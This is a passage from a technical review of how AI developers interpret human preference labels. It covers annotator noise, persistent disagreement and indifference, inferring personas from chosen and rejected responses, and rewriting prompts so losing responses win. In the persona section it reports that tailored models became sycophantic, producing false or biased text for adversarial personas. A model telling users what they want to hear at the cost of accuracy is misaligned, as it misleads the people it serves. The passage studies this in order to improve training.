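A better test is whether a context inferred from some choices predicts others. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to simulate five users and to infer a persona for each from a sample of their choices. Without a persona as context, the trained model predicted 52.8% of the users' other choices. With a persona inferred from 32 choices, it predicted 76.2%, close to the 80.3% it achieved with the users' true personas. A description that only revealed the winners of those 32 pairs would not have helped the model predict new ones.

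Plausibility matters because, for almost any response, someone can invent a context in which it wins. For example, a teacher collecting common mistakes would prefer an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital. Pitis and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They left out prompts with an explicitly correct answer, and required both responses to be high quality and each criterion to be one that "a nontrivial portion of humans" would adopt. But GPT-4 Turbo decided whether an item met these requirements. The researchers themselves checked only whether the right response won in the given context, so the datasets don't show how common the contexts are.

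How common a context must be depends on how the model will use it. If users mention the context, the model can learn a rare one without giving worse answers to anyone else. A shopper who mentions being in a shop can get B, even if only one user in a thousand is in one. B must still be the better answer in that context. Otherwise, the model learns to give bad answers whenever a prompt mentions it.

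If users don't mention their context, the model needs a default, and the best one depends on how common each context is and how much the choice of response matters in it. Suppose 5% of the people who ask about heat pumps are in a shop, and everyone else gains 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B. B is the better default on average only if each shopper gains more than 19 units from getting B instead of A. Preference pairs don't record how common shoppers are or how much they gain, so developers have to get both from elsewhere or have the model ask users for their context.

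## Telling noise, disagreement and indifference apart

How developers should handle the 30 votes for the short answer depends on whether those votes were slips, steady preferences or forced choices by people with no preference. Developers can't distinguish these cases using anonymous votes alone, however many they collect, but Saravanan and colleagues worked out which extra questions make it possible.

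### Three worlds with the same vote

In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which sets that person's chances of preferring A, preferring B or having no strict preference. Having no strict preference covers ties, indecision and refusals to judge. If the form offers only A and B, the model assumes that an annotator without a preference picks one as if by tossing a fair coin. Three numbers then describe a preference pair:

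- The direction, μ, is the average answer when A counts as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0. A 70/30 vote gives μ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- The persistent disagreement, τ, is a variance between annotators. Each annotator has an average answer, m, over many imagined repeats of the question, and τ measures how much m varies from person to person.
- The share without a preference, α, is the proportion of answers that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it.

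Anonymous votes reveal μ but only set limits on τ and α. Any combination of τ and α is possible as long as α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ². For the heat pump vote, α could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and if α is 0, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

A 70/30 vote for response A over response B has a different cause in each of three invented worlds. In the wavering world, every annotator picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. In the split world, 70% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the indifferent world, 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, so half of them pick A and half pick B.

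| | Wavering | Split | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices won by A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two different annotators disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| The same annotator, asked twice, disagrees | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| Answers if annotators can abstain (A / B / neither) | 70 / 30 / 0 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 60 |

In every world, two different annotators pick different responses 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The worlds differ in how often the same annotator changes their answer when asked again. In the indifferent world, only the 60% without a preference change their answer, and they do so half the time, so 30% of repeat answers differ from the first.

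Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers ask for more information when many annotators have no preference, personalize when few lack a preference but persistent disagreement is high, and denoise when indifference and persistent disagreement are both low. But if two situations produce the same votes, any test that uses only anonymous votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

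### From two rates to persistent disagreement

The gap between the two disagreement rates equals half of τ. This follows from counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The product of two choices is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2.

For two different annotators, the average product is μ², because their choices are independent. For one annotator asked twice, it is m², which then has to be averaged over all annotators. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

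different-annotator rate − same-annotator rate = (average of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2

since the average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance. The gap is 0 in the wavering world, 42 percentage points in the split world and 12 in the indifferent world, so τ is 0, 0.84 and 0.24.

The gap is 0.24 even though nobody in the indifferent world prefers B, because people who always pick A differ from people who pick at random. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that some group prefers the losing response.

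A fourth world shows why developers also need an abstain option. Suppose about 82% of annotators lean towards A and 18% towards B, and each picks the response they lean towards 82% of the time. A again wins 70% of the votes, different annotators disagree 42% of the time, and the same annotator disagrees with themselves 30% of the time. Both disagreement rates match those in the indifferent world, even though nearly a fifth of annotators here favour B. If annotators could abstain, 60% would do so in the indifferent world and none would in the fourth. An abstain option alone isn't enough either, because the wavering and split worlds would both still produce a 70/30 result.

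The fair-coin assumption may not hold. If annotators without a preference tend to pick the response on the left, or the longer one, the less preferred response can even win the vote. Suppose 30% of annotators firmly prefer B, nobody prefers A, and the remaining 70% don't care and click on whichever response comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 70 to 30. Asking everyone again in the same order would make this look like real disagreement, since nobody would change their answer, but swapping the order would expose the problem.

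The model also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given the person's type. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data they generated from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated pairs that called for denoising, personalizing or asking for more information, and gave all three groups the same votes. A rule that used only the votes chose the right action about as often as chance. Adding repeats or an abstain option fixed some of the errors, and with both, the rule reliably chose the right action for all three groups. These simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how real annotators behave.

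Estimating τ for a single pair also takes many repeated answers. With 100 answers, a measured same-annotator rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Few datasets repeat one pair that often, but the rule also holds for averages, so developers could re-ask a few hundred different pairs once each and estimate the average τ for the whole dataset.

### Asking people twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

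| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If everyone were equally consistent, a 68% rate of making the same choice twice would mean that each person picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If we treat that favourite as the true preference, the flip rate would then be 0.2. Repeats can provide an estimate that the votes alone can't. The estimate may be somewhat high, because a preference that became a tie at the second session also counted as a change.

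With 75 comparisons, sampling error alone means the true overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. The retest also can't show how much disagreement is persistent, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, which leaves no rate of agreement between annotators to compare with.

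Slight preferences had low consistency, so the researchers dropped them and used only the 291 pairs with a strong preference. That gives a reward model clearer labels, but no examples of cases where people hardly mind which answer they get.

### Answers without a preference behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this and later survey research on unsteady answers to annotators.

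A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". Constructed preferences still contain some information, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to train a model on a weak preference, such as when someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, because these reveal nothing about what the person values.

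The wavering world could therefore contain people who clearly prefer A but often slip, or people who mildly prefer A and whose choice depends on their mood. Correcting the votes to 100/0 makes sense for slips but would exaggerate a mild preference. Repeating the same question doesn't separate these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also changing the wording or the order of the responses, to see what the answer depends on.

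They looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, which use a 100-point scale rather than preference pairs. In PRISM, the same person rated two nearly identical items in 683 cases, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of those, the prompt and response were exactly the same. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

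Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They chose these cases for their inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. They also distinguished the two types mainly by content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about. Their finding that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

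The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether the prompt was harmful, because those annotators also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts' harm 13.2 points higher on average.

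This shows that filtering out inconsistent annotators can change what a dataset teaches, but not that the remaining judgments are better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly favor severe annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering improves reward models. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

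Some apparent inconsistency may also reflect a preference that one comparison can't express. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that people can care about how a system behaves across many cases. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat two political parties equally might favour an answer that criticizes one party in one comparison and an answer that criticizes the other party in the next. The two choices seem to conflict, but both follow from the same principle.

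### When more than one answer will do

A forced choice always produces a loser, even if the annotator would have been happy with either response. In the memory study, which allowed ties, participants rated the two responses as about the same in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so ties may be more common in ordinary data.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They wrote 107 prompts about subjects on which Malaysians of different backgrounds might disagree, such as religion and the use of the national language at work. For each prompt, three of the twenty Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. Participants could accept any number of the responses, including none, and gave a short reason for each judgment.

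Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70.1%). For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants, so choosing a single winner would discard a response with majority support. Forty-four prompts had no unique winner, so a procedure that had to name one would have chosen arbitrarily.

The 79% that Chua and colleagues interpret as hidden consensus follows almost entirely from how often people accepted responses. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The study is better evidence that individuals often find several responses acceptable than that they agree on which ones.

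Accepting both responses is also different from being indifferent between them. All 100 people in the heat pump example might find both answers acceptable while 70 still firmly prefer the detailed one, in which case B would lose without being a bad answer.

Even a recorded tie can have two meanings. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when a person has no reason to favour either option, from conflict, when strong reasons pull in opposite directions. In their runaway trolley example, a person choosing whether to hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while a person choosing whether to save their mother or 1,000 strangers is conflicted. Someone who strongly and equally wants an answer about heat pumps to be complete and to be short may also be conflicted, and unable to choose between a thorough response and a brief one.

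A single abstain button would merge these states, and Saravanan and colleagues show that the form needs separate options to distinguish them. Even a single button can help, though. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

Developers can already train on recorded ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one that also assigns a probability to ties, and Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose another such extension. Both methods need data from annotators who could report a tie, because a forced choice hides ties.

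### Choosing from three responses

Developers can also get more information from each annotator by offering another response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studied what developers can learn if each person answers only one question. In its model, a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as length, and the weights vary between people.

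Suppose half the population gives length a positive weight and the other half gives it an equally large negative weight. Every pair then splits 50/50, whatever the size of the weights. Even with infinitely many annotators, two strongly opposed groups look the same as a population that doesn't care about length.

Asking each person to pick the best of three responses removes this ambiguity. If the heat pump example includes a medium-length answer C, the three worlds no longer produce the same votes:

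| World | A (detailed) | C (medium) | B (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Split | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Indifferent | 60% | 20% | 20% |

These figures assume that C's score is halfway between the other two in the wavering world, that nobody in the split world likes C best, and that people without a preference are equally likely to choose any of the three responses. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, under mild conditions, enough varied three-way choices determine the whole distribution of weights.

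The proof relies on the weighted-sum model, which real preferences may not follow. Three-way choices also can't show whether each person's preference is stable or changes from day to day. If everyone wanted detail on 70% of days and brevity on 30%, the votes would be 70/0/30, the same as if 70% of people always wanted detail and 30% always wanted brevity. Telling these cases apart still requires asking the same person again.

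### Linking answers from the same person

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined what developers lose by not recording who gave which answer. They assumed that people belong to types with different reward functions, and that developers want one model that maximizes the average reward across types. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal how responses rank by average reward. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to any preference model in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with its reward.

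Most practical training methods also can't estimate from anonymous data how much rewards vary between types. Knowing that two labels came from the same person makes an estimate possible. The calculation starts by subtracting the square of A's overall share from the chance that one person picks A twice. The difference is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 in the wavering world, 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in the split world and 0.55 − 0.49 = 0.06 in the indifferent world. Each difference is a quarter of τ, so Shirali and colleagues reached the same quantity as Saravanan and colleagues by a different method, apart from the factor of four.

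The method doesn't require asking anyone the same question twice. It trains a model on pairs of labels that the same person gave to different questions, then uses that model to predict what would happen if one question were repeated. It uses the resulting variance to correct the DPO loss. An anonymous identifier for each annotator would provide the necessary data, but the prediction depends on how well the model generalizes from different questions to repeated ones.

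Shirali and colleagues also considered a much richer dataset, in which someone from every type labels every pair. Training with a modified DPO loss can then find the model with the best average reward, but the loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They proved that with more than three types, no loss of this kind that uses the pairs with disagreement is guaranteed to find the best model.

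Agreement can reveal how strongly people disagree, because people sometimes pick the response they score lower. Suppose one type of person scores A higher by 2 and another scores B higher by 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one person of each type will both pick A 24% of the time and both pick B 9% of the time. Agreement on A is more common because the preference for A is stronger, and the ratio is e^(2 − 1), or about 2.7. If both types always picked the response they scored higher, they would never agree, and their choices would contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

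The researchers tested this loss on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% with anonymous labels to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The simulation redrew the three types' choices until they all agreed. Doing this with real people would be expensive, and it would be impossible if they disagreed and never changed their answers.

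### Steady choices with different meanings

Asking annotators the same question again can show that their choices are steady, but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who rate how "helpful" a response is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each would give the same answers next week, so their disagreement would look persistent even if they all wanted the same thing from a chatbot.

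In the heat pump example, an annotator might pick B every time because they think "helpful" means quick to use, even though they would rather receive A. If most of the 30 votes for B came from annotators like this, a model that learned to give them short answers would be personalizing to their misunderstanding of the instructions. Developers should rewrite the instructions instead.

Annotators can also make the same mistake repeatedly. If the short answer wrongly claimed that heat pumps burn gas, someone who didn't know better would miss the error both times. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ includes stable differences in how annotators interpret the task and doesn't show whether a disagreement reflects different values. What developers owe people who consistently prefer the losing response is a separate question.

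Researchers need other methods to find out what a consistent choice means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether groups that otherwise give similar ratings differ on particular items. Changing the question can also help. Participants in the memory study were asked which answer they would prefer to receive, which leaves less room for different interpretations than asking which is more helpful.

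## Reusing a rejected response by asking who would prefer it

Developers often can't ask annotators more questions, because the votes are anonymous and the labelling is over. They can still consider what sort of person would have picked the losing response in a preference pair. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer this question for thousands of pairs, then trained a smaller model to adapt its answers to the people described.

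One of their examples is a prompt about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer the winning response, which answers directly. The losing response also covers how to package the brownies, so a practical person may prefer it.

### Inferring a persona from a pair

In the first step, persona inference, a language model reads the prompt, both responses and a label for the one the user chose, then writes a one-sentence description of that user. The researchers swap the labels to get a second persona, for the losing response. They instruct the model to describe general traits and needs rather than copy details from the responses. They also steer away from attributes such as race to limit stereotyping.

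They used four datasets:

- BeaverTails contains questions on 14 sensitive subjects, such as privacy and politics.
- SHP contains questions from Reddit, where the answer with more upvotes wins.
- HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, which the researchers limited to a single turn.
- Mnemonic contains vocabulary words with memory aids, where the winner is the one that helps students learn.

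Some losing responses in BeaverTails and SHP are harmful or false. A persona for one of these would describe someone who is unethical or enjoys misleading people. The researchers didn't want a model to serve such a person, so they kept only BeaverTails responses labelled safe and SHP answers with at least ten upvotes.

GPT-4o checked each persona by reading it with the prompt and both responses, then picking the response that person would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended response. LLaMA-3.1-405B, the best open model, reached 91%, and its accuracy was only about 6 points lower for losing responses than for winning ones. Three PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed with 90% of 100 sampled GPT-4o judgments.

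A persona can score well by revealing which response is meant, as can a context inferred from a known choice. For example, one persona describes a user who wants advice on protecting themselves "rather than simply being told what not to do", which reveals that one response offered such advice and the other refused. The test also can't show that anyone who voted for a losing response resembled its persona.

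Three PhD students rated 80 of the BeaverTails personas. They found the personas for winning and losing responses similarly plausible, but thought those for losing responses would apply to slightly fewer people. These ratings are guesses about how common a taste is, and the students agreed only moderately.

The personas also help describe a dataset. In BeaverTails, "meticulous" appeared mostly in personas for winning responses, and "concise" and "to-the-point" mostly in those for losing ones, the same division as in the heat pump example. For the memory aids, "step-by-step" was typical of personas for winners and "story-like" of those for losers.

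### Training a model to follow personas

The second step, persona tailoring, teaches a model to produce a response from a prompt and a persona. Balepur and colleagues used LLaMA-405B to write the personas. They tried three ways to adapt LLaMA-8B: putting five examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and DPO after fine-tuning.

Their main version used only the personas of winning responses. For DPO, they added the winner's persona to the prompt and left the pair unchanged. They used the personas of losing responses only to test whether the model could adapt to less common needs.

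The comparison was with a model that had gone through ordinary DPO and received the same personas at test time. Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, compared the two models' answers for quality and for fit to the persona. The researchers combined the results in one score:

score = 100 × ½ [(2p − 1) + (2q − 1)]

Here p is the tailored model's share of wins on personalization, leaving out ties, and q is its share on quality. A score of 0 means the models are even, and 100 means the tailored model won every decided comparison. The score can hide a trade-off, because a gain in personalization can cancel an equal loss of quality.

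For most tests, the researchers took the persona from a similar training prompt so that it wouldn't reveal the answer. They also tested personas from the same pair when these were available.

| Test | Winners' personas | Losers' personas |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, persona from a similar prompt | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| BeaverTails, persona from the same pair | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| HH-RLHF, persona from a similar prompt | 3.3 | 35.6 |
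| HH-RLHF, persona from the same pair | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Mnemonic, persona from a similar prompt | 20.7 | 13.3 |

Balepur and colleagues report an average gain over ordinary DPO of 23.7 for losers' personas and 13.4 for winners' personas, though the five results in the table for losers' personas average 23.3. A gain of 23.7 corresponds to winning about 62% of decided comparisons. They attribute the difference between the two gains to the common tastes that winning responses reflect. Ordinary DPO trains on those responses, so its model already partly suits people with those tastes, even without learning to use personas.

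The difference comes mostly from HH-RLHF, where about 20% of the answers repeated themselves without ending. When the researchers removed those answers, the gains for losers' personas fell to 14.4 and 20.2, and the gains for winners' personas turned into losses of 10.4 and 11.9. The overall averages would then be about 17 and 6. Tailoring still helps more with uncommon needs, but it can make answers worse for people whom ordinary DPO already serves.

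Eight students then tested the models with human-written personas. For each of twelve prompts, four of the students each wrote three personas, 144 in all, and rated both models' answers from 1 to 5. On prompts from BeaverTails, the tailored model's answers fit the personas significantly better and answered the question about as well. On HH-RLHF, the tailored model gained slightly more in personalization than it lost in answering the question. Each student wrote three different personas for the same prompt, so some were probably rating answers for an imagined person.

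A larger model may not need this training. LLaMA-405B, with only examples in its prompt, beat the tailored 8-billion-parameter model by 2.3 on BeaverTails, 24.3 on Mnemonic and 91.0 on HH-RLHF.

### Reliance on model judges

Apart from the students' ratings, the evidence for tailoring comes from Prometheus's verdicts. On 50 comparisons of personalization, these matched the verdicts of two of the authors 62% of the time, where guessing among win, loss and tie would give 33%. Averaging such noisy verdicts can still reveal a large difference, but it would not remove any bias Prometheus shares with the models.

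Newer judges have trouble too. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a user's conversation history and a response that either used the history properly or contained a planted error. People identified 94.4% of the responses that neglected a relevant preference, while the strongest judge identified 63.9%. In many of the cases they missed, judges marked the response as flawed but misclassified the error as using information that should have been ignored. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly.

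Real users also notice problems that model judges miss. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a personalized research assistant that did well with simulated users and model judges. Interviews with 21 people who used it revealed nine kinds of error that the judges had not detected, such as overstating a user's expertise. When judges tried to predict whether users would be satisfied, they never did better than always guessing the most common answer. Of 31 papers on personalization at a leading 2025 conference, only two included studies with real end users.

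### Personas a model should not follow

A model that learns to satisfy every persona can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues found that adversarial, irrelevant or sensitive personas could make their model produce false, biased or off-topic text. Even a sincere user could receive one-sided information that confirms what they already believe. The model's training data contained no personas that it should have refused or ignored.

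They propose three safeguards but did not test them. Developers could add harmful personas to the training data and teach the model to decline them, tell the model in its system prompt to ignore harmful requests, or screen personas before the model receives them.

Irrelevant personas need a different solution, such as sending the prompt to a model that doesn't use personas or falling back on a default persona. The researchers tested a default persona, a fixed description based on words typical of the winners' personas. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the combined score by 11.6 on BeaverTails and 18.1 on Mnemonic, but lowered it by 40.2 on HH-RLHF.

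### Using losing responses as targets

If a losing response suits the person its persona describes, a developer could also train the model to produce that response whenever the persona appears. For DPO, this means reversing the pair so that the losing response becomes the preferred one when the prompt includes its persona. Balepur and colleagues tried this too, with much less encouraging results.

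The table compares the combined score with that of the same method without personas. All the tests used personas for the losing responses, which should favour training on those responses.

| Training data | Fine-tuning, HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning, Mnemonic | DPO, HH-RLHF | DPO, Mnemonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners and their personas | +17.4 | +29.6 | +19.6 | +25.9 |
| Losers and their personas | +21.5 | +26.7 | −5.0 | −19.6 |
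| Both | +12.3 | +21.9 | +2.1 | +20.3 |

Fine-tuning on losing responses worked about as well here as fine-tuning on winning ones, but it did not help on BeaverTails, where it scored −3.8. Prompting gave even more uneven results. Examples with losing responses produced a gain of 69.1 on Mnemonic, compared with 9.5 for examples with winning responses, but a small loss of 1.4 on HH-RLHF.

The comparison model had no personas, so these gains don't show that the losing responses themselves were useful. A better test is whether using both winners and losers, with their personas, improves on using only winners with theirs. Across the three datasets and both kinds of test persona, adding the losers to fine-tuning raised the score in one case, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training with personas, whether they accompany winning or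 losing responses.

With DPO, adding losing responses did more damage. On BeaverTails, it turned a gain of 12.9 into a loss of 19.0. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on both kinds of response learned to follow the personas, winning 76.6% of comparisons on personalization and losing 8.2%. But its answers became worse, winning only 9.6% of comparisons on quality and losing 72.2%.

Part of this drop may come from how quality was measured. When Prometheus compared quality, it was given the prompt and the answers but not the persona, so it could penalize a short answer written for someone who wanted one. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model trained only on winners received the same personas and lost on quality much less often, in 47.6% of comparisons. The experiment was also small, with basic DPO training sets of 982, 423 and 132 pairs, and the researchers ran each configuration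 once without tuning its settings. The result is a reason for caution about using losing responses this way, but it doesn't prove that DPO can't learn from them.

### Preferred by someone, best for someone

Balepur and colleagues suggest a reason for the failure. A persona can correctly explain why someone would prefer the losing response, even when another response would suit that person better. DPO may then reinforce the faults that made most people reject it.

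In the heat pump example, suppose a shopper would get 1 unit of utility from the detailed answer A and 2 from the short answer B. The label "this shopper prefers B to A" is correct. But the shopper might get 9 units from another short answer that also explains which size of pump to buy. The pair can't show this because it contains only A and B.

A response that most people rejected is more likely than a winning one to have faults that matter to everyone. Inferring a persona who would prefer it can hide those faults by treating the whole difference between the responses as a matter of taste. In one BeaverTails pair, the user asks where to find legal advice about preventing injuries, and the losing response claims that the CDC, the US public health agency, provides comprehensive legal advice on its website. The inferred persona is a direct person who likes concise sources, but that person would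 still want a source of legal advice, and the CDC does not give it.

Fine-tuning on a losing response that is shorter but less accurate teaches the model to imitate the error along with the brevity. DPO can exaggerate both, because it amplifies whatever separates the two responses. In one case, a preference for three headings over two led a model to write 81. The reversed pair favours both brevity and lower accuracy, and the model can't learn from it that the person wanted only brevity.

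One remedy is to compare more than two responses before deciding what suits a persona. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) does this for explanations of fact-checking verdicts. A simulated reader with a given persona first picks a favourite from several candidates. Because the reader may pick an explanation just for being well written, the method then finds two personas with different favourites and has each simulated reader compare the two favourites. It keeps the pair only if the readers prefer different explanations. General writing quality can't explain both choices, so they are more likely to reflect how well each explanation suits the persona. Each favourite is still only the best of the candidates, and no real reader chose it.

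### Rewriting the prompt to fit the response

A developer can write a request that the losing response answers well, instead of imagining a reader who would like it. A response that fails a prompt for a thorough explanation of heat pumps might be right for a prompt that asks for two sentences.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to prompts with several explicit requirements. Suppose a prompt has six requirements, one response meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first would normally win by four to three, even though it fails E and F, which the other meets. The method reverses E and F, for instance by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words", so the first response now meets all six requirements and the second meets only D. The method can do the same for the second response,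 so each wins under its own version of the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, this improved on ordinary DPO by 4.6 and 2.5 points on two tests of multi-turn instruction following.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It deletes from the prompt the requirements that a response missed, so the response counts as a success under the shorter prompt. It also keeps the original prompt in the data.

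Reversing or deleting requirements is mechanical, and the resulting prompt may not describe what the response did well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, start from the response instead:

1. A model attempts a prompt several times, and the researchers keep responses that meet some of the requirements but not all.
2. Using a hint from the larger model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model corrects its response. The corrected version beats the failed one under the original prompt.
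3. If the failed response is coherent, true, safe and complete, Gemini writes a new prompt that it fully satisfies.
4. A separate check accepts the new prompt only if the corrected version is clearly worse under it. The failed response then becomes the winner of a reverse pair.

One prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock and required an answer in Ukrainian that followed several wording rules. The model instead named Russia, the largest country by area. The new prompt asks for the largest country, so the answer about the clock becomes the losing response.

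Only 282 of the 2,428 failed responses that met at least half of their requirements led to a reverse pair. Training then used ordinary DPO on these pairs and 1,443 pairs with the original prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested the model on 146 new cases by checking whether its implicit scores favoured the failed response under the prompt written for it. After training on the original pairs alone, the scores favoured that response in only 6.8% of cases. In the other 93%, training had made the model less inclined towards a response that was right for the prompt, so the penalty for losing under one prompt had spread to others. Adding the reverse pairs raised the share to 62.3%, and the scores still favoured the corrected response under the original prompts in every case. But the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero, so the reverse pairs mostly undid the damage rather than creating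 a strong preference.

Repeating 282 of the original pairs left the figure at 6.8%, while mechanically reversed requirements raised it to 32.9%. Because Gemini had both written and checked the prompts, the researchers also had people judge 200 cases, half of them from another model. In 99% of cases, a majority of the judges preferred the failed response under its new prompt.

The effect on the model's answers was smaller. On a three-turn instruction test in eight languages, the model scored 77.8 before training, 76.4 after training on the original pairs and 79.2 with the reverse pairs added. The main version had about two reverse pairs for every ten original ones. Raising that to three lowered the score on another instruction test from 35.5 to 32.8, below the 34.4 from training without reverse pairs.

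Ordinary DPO therefore benefited from losing responses here, unlike in the persona experiments. The filtering probably accounts for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues excluded responses with factual errors and required the rest to satisfy the new prompt completely, so another answer was less likely to be much better. A one-sentence persona specifies far less than these prompts did. The reverse pairs also made up only a sixth of the data.

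As with invented contexts, a prompt can fit a response perfectly even if people wouldn't send it. The new prompt in the clock example, for instance, requires the answer to begin with the English word "Grandfather". Most of the reverse pairs involved format or wording, so they are weak evidence about differences in taste that users don't state.

### Inferring a persona from many choices

One choice can have many explanations. Balepur and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what to eat and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person might like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or short answers. Several choices by the same person would help tell these apart.

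*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) infers lasting preferences from a real user's earlier comparisons and separates them from the needs of the moment. For each comparison, a language model reads the conversation and both responses and represents the likely reason for the choice as a list of numbers. The method then replaces this list with the nearest entry in a shared table of up to 256 patterns, which it learns from all the users in the training data. People who choose for similar reasons therefore share entries, even if their conversations were about different subjects. The method combines the user's entries with the current conversation to predict what the user will want in it.

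The losing responses matter at the first step because the reason for a choice depends on what the person turned down. If 30 people regularly choose short answers, their records show those answers winning, so the method doesn't have to invent a person to explain why a short answer lost the overall vote.

The researchers tested the method on people and conversations not in the training data. The table shows how often a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, predicted the user's choice when given each method's description of the user.

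| Information about the user | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Persona inference | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| EpiPersona | 59.4% | 66.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so all the methods predict individual choices poorly. EpiPersona beats having no information by about 3 points on PRISM and by less than 2 on Chatbot Arena, where the margin of error is about 4 points. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, since PRISM participants sometimes rated nearly identical responses very differently. The test also measures only whether a description predicts choices, not whether a model that used the description would write better answers.

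EpiPersona's clearest advantage is in unfamiliar situations. Its accuracy was 4.3 points lower when the current conversation differed from the user's earlier ones than when it was similar. The drop was 17.8 points for persona inference and 14.4 points for another method that describes users in text. These results support the idea that separating lasting preferences from the situation helps, though the data are mostly in English and cover only general conversation.

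A persona based on a person's real choices also creates a privacy risk that an invented one does not. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could reveal political beliefs, health conditions or income that the person never mentioned, and that others could use it for surveillance or targeted persuasion. They suggest keeping each user's data on their own device or adding random noise to the stored representations, but did not test either.

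## Learning the preferences of minority groups

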